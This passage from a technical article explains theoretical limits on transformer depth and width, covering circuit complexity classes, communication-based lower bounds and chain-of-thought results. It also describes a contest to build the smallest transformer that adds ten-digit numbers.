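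Chawla and Dhiman also delay building each memory query until just before the head that uses it. Together, the two changes reduced the merged model's width from 6,912 to 5,632 and its checkpoint from 22 to 18.1 GB. The width depends on the largest number of values in the stream at any one time. It fell by only 1,280 because the 6,400 outputs belong to three successive layers and had never all been in the stream at once.

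### Lower bounds on depth

A lower bound on the number of layers depends on assumptions about the transformer. In the doubling design for parity, each head reads one position at a distance fixed in advance. If a transformer has one such head per layer, each layer can at most double the number of input bits that affect a position. After nine layers, at most 512 bits can affect a position, so computing the parity of 1,000 bits takes at least 10 layers and the doubling design is optimal. The counting program needs only one layer because its head averages all positions, which this assumption rules out.

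Papailiopoulos reports that Claude Code gave a clean argument that its four-layer SUBLEQ machine needs all four layers. The argument can't apply to every transformer, because ALTA's interpreter executes an instruction in three layers by using a much larger MLP. Sah's proof that computing a threshold takes two gated layers also rests on assumptions, namely that there are no biases and no minimum scale.

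Circuit complexity gives more general limits. *A CPU Inside an LLM* cites a 2023 proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The proof assumes that the transformer uses numbers with O(log n) bits for inputs of length n, has position codes that are easy to compute, and emits no intermediate tokens.

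Parity, addition, multiplication and division are all in TC⁰, so the theorem allows fixed-depth transformers for them at every length. Sah points out that his circuit lacks reliable division because of his choice of layout and precision, not because of its fixed depth. His circuit empties the DeltaNet memory at every token, which keeps it within TC⁰. Recurrent layers that keep their memory, as Qwenputer's do, can go beyond TC⁰.

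The argument that an interpreter for arbitrary programs needs the loop assumes that TC⁰ differs from P. A SUBLEQ program can evaluate a logical circuit one gate at a time, and circuit evaluation is P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. If a fixed-depth transformer could run that program in one pass for circuits of every size, all those problems would be in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that they are not, but nobody has proved it.

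Some limits hold without any unproved assumption. If precision stays fixed as inputs grow, a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve only problems in the circuit class AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC⁰, so a fixed-depth transformer that computes parity must use more precise numbers for longer inputs, as the counting program does.

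### What logarithmic depth adds

A transformer can track five objects through a sequence of n swaps if its depth grows with log n. The objects have 120 possible arrangements, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the result of combining any two rearrangements. Each layer combines pairs of rearrangements, doubling the number of swaps each one covers, so a million swaps take 20 layers. David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that no fixed depth is enough for all lengths unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth can solve.

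*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that logarithmic depth is enough for every regular language, a class that includes this example, and for deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected. Following a chain of k links by doubling takes about log₂ k layers, or three for the eight-step paths in Wu and colleagues' experiment. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a nearly matching lower bound, on the order of log k layers, which holds when the combined width of the transformer's heads is much smaller than the input length and k grows as a power of that length.

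This lower bound depends on the conjecture that parallel computers need about log n rounds of communication to tell one cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes when each computer's memory is much smaller than the input.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can also run longer computations by emitting tokens. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer of width O(log n) can compute the same function as any circuit with T gates if it emits about T tokens. Percepta's interpreter also relies on emitting more tokens instead of adding layers.

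### Lower bounds on width

The simplest lower bound on width comes from counting addresses. A machine that addresses n columns needs n different codes, and d entries of ±1 give only 2^d codes, so each address needs at least log₂ n such entries. The SUBLEQ machine uses this minimum. Percepta's parabola and the circle in the graph constructions use only two dimensions because their entries can take many more values, but distinguishing those values requires more precision.

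Communication arguments give stronger bounds. In one such argument, Alice holds n bits and puts them at every second position of a transformer's input. Bob puts a marker immediately before one of them, and the model must output the bit that follows the marker at the last token. In a one-layer transformer, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her bits, and the last token's query is fixed, so Alice can compute her share of each head's attention without knowing where Bob put the marker. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted sum of her values (m numbers) and the sum of the weights (one number). Bob adds his own share and computes the model's answer.

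With H heads and p bits per number, Alice sends H(m + 1)p bits. If that were less than n, two different strings of bits would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer at a position where they differ. Hence

```
H(m + 1)p ≥ n
```

For a million bits and 16-bit numbers, the heads need about 62,500 dimensions in total. With two layers, a width on the order of log n is enough. The first layer copies each marker to its right-hand neighbour, and the second finds the marked bit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used this argument in *One-layer Transformers Fail to Solve the Induction Heads Task* (2024).

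Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended such bounds to more layers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-layer Transformer* (2024). They proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers L needs a width that grows as a power of n to apply, in sequence, L functions listed in its input. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but it covers only transformers in which a position can't attend to later ones, so it doesn't apply to ALTA or the 2023 machine, whose positions attend in both directions.

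A compiler can make room for a program in a pretrained host by clearing K of the host's existing dimensions, but this damages the host. Sah proves that, without retraining, the mean squared error in the residual stream is at least the sum of the K smallest variances along its principal directions. For example, if four directions have variances of 9, 4, 2 and 1, clearing two dimensions loses at least 3 of the total variance of 16. The bound applies to error in the vectors and doesn't predict how much worse the text becomes; the evidence is Sah's failed attempt to make room in Granite.

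### The smallest transformers that add ten-digit numbers

In *The Art of Transformer Programming*, Leviathan (2022) set the weights of a standard decoder by hand for sorting, searching and addition. In 2026, Papailiopoulos started a contest over size by asking two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and OpenAI's Codex's had 1,644, and other programmers soon built smaller ones.

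An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must contain self-attention and write its answer one token at a time, and the code that runs it may not contain any logic specific to addition. Papailiopoulos's leaderboard ranks hand-set and trained models separately. These were the leaders as of April 2026:

| | Hand-set | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 | 62 |
| Layers | 1 | 1 |
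| Width | 2 | 3 |
| MLP hidden units | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

*57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes an even smaller trained model. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the same task and accuracy threshold, but only for trained models.

The contest counts unique parameters, so a number that appears in several places counts once, and fixed position codes don't count. A standard layer with a gated MLP and the same dimensions as the ten-parameter model has 28 matrix entries, and a table of codes for ten digits adds another 20. The model has only ten parameters because it reuses values and computes the digit codes from a formula. *TinyAdder*, a hand-set model with 36 parameters, uses a similar rule in which a direct copy counts as zero and one value sent to many outputs counts as one. Counting this way leaves out the information in the architecture,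 such as which entries are equal and which are zero.

It also ignores precision. The 36-parameter model lowers each attention score by ln 10 for each position of distance, so the weight falls tenfold with each position. One head can then add up digits according to their place value. For example, to check whether a carry reaches the thousands digit of 1,999 + 2,001, a model can weight the hundreds, tens and ones digit sums by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The total is 9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 10, so there is a carry, whereas 1,999 + 2,000 gives 9.99 and no carry.

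With ten-digit numbers, the model may have to distinguish 10 from 9.99999999. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, which is too coarse, so the model uses 64-bit numbers. ALTA's addition program doesn't need this precision, but it takes a separate pass for each digit.

Hand-set models can be smaller than trained ones because gradient descent doesn't have to find them. Several entrants who trained their models saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters. Better factorizations and training methods later brought the record for trained models down to 311 and then 62, so the drop was due to the methods of the time, not a minimum size. Nobody has proved that ten parameters is the minimum for hand-set models either.

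Sah's six-digit circuit in Qwen is far larger than the contest models, but it also subtracts and multiplies, and it has to work inside ordinary text. The contest models receive only sums in a fixed format.
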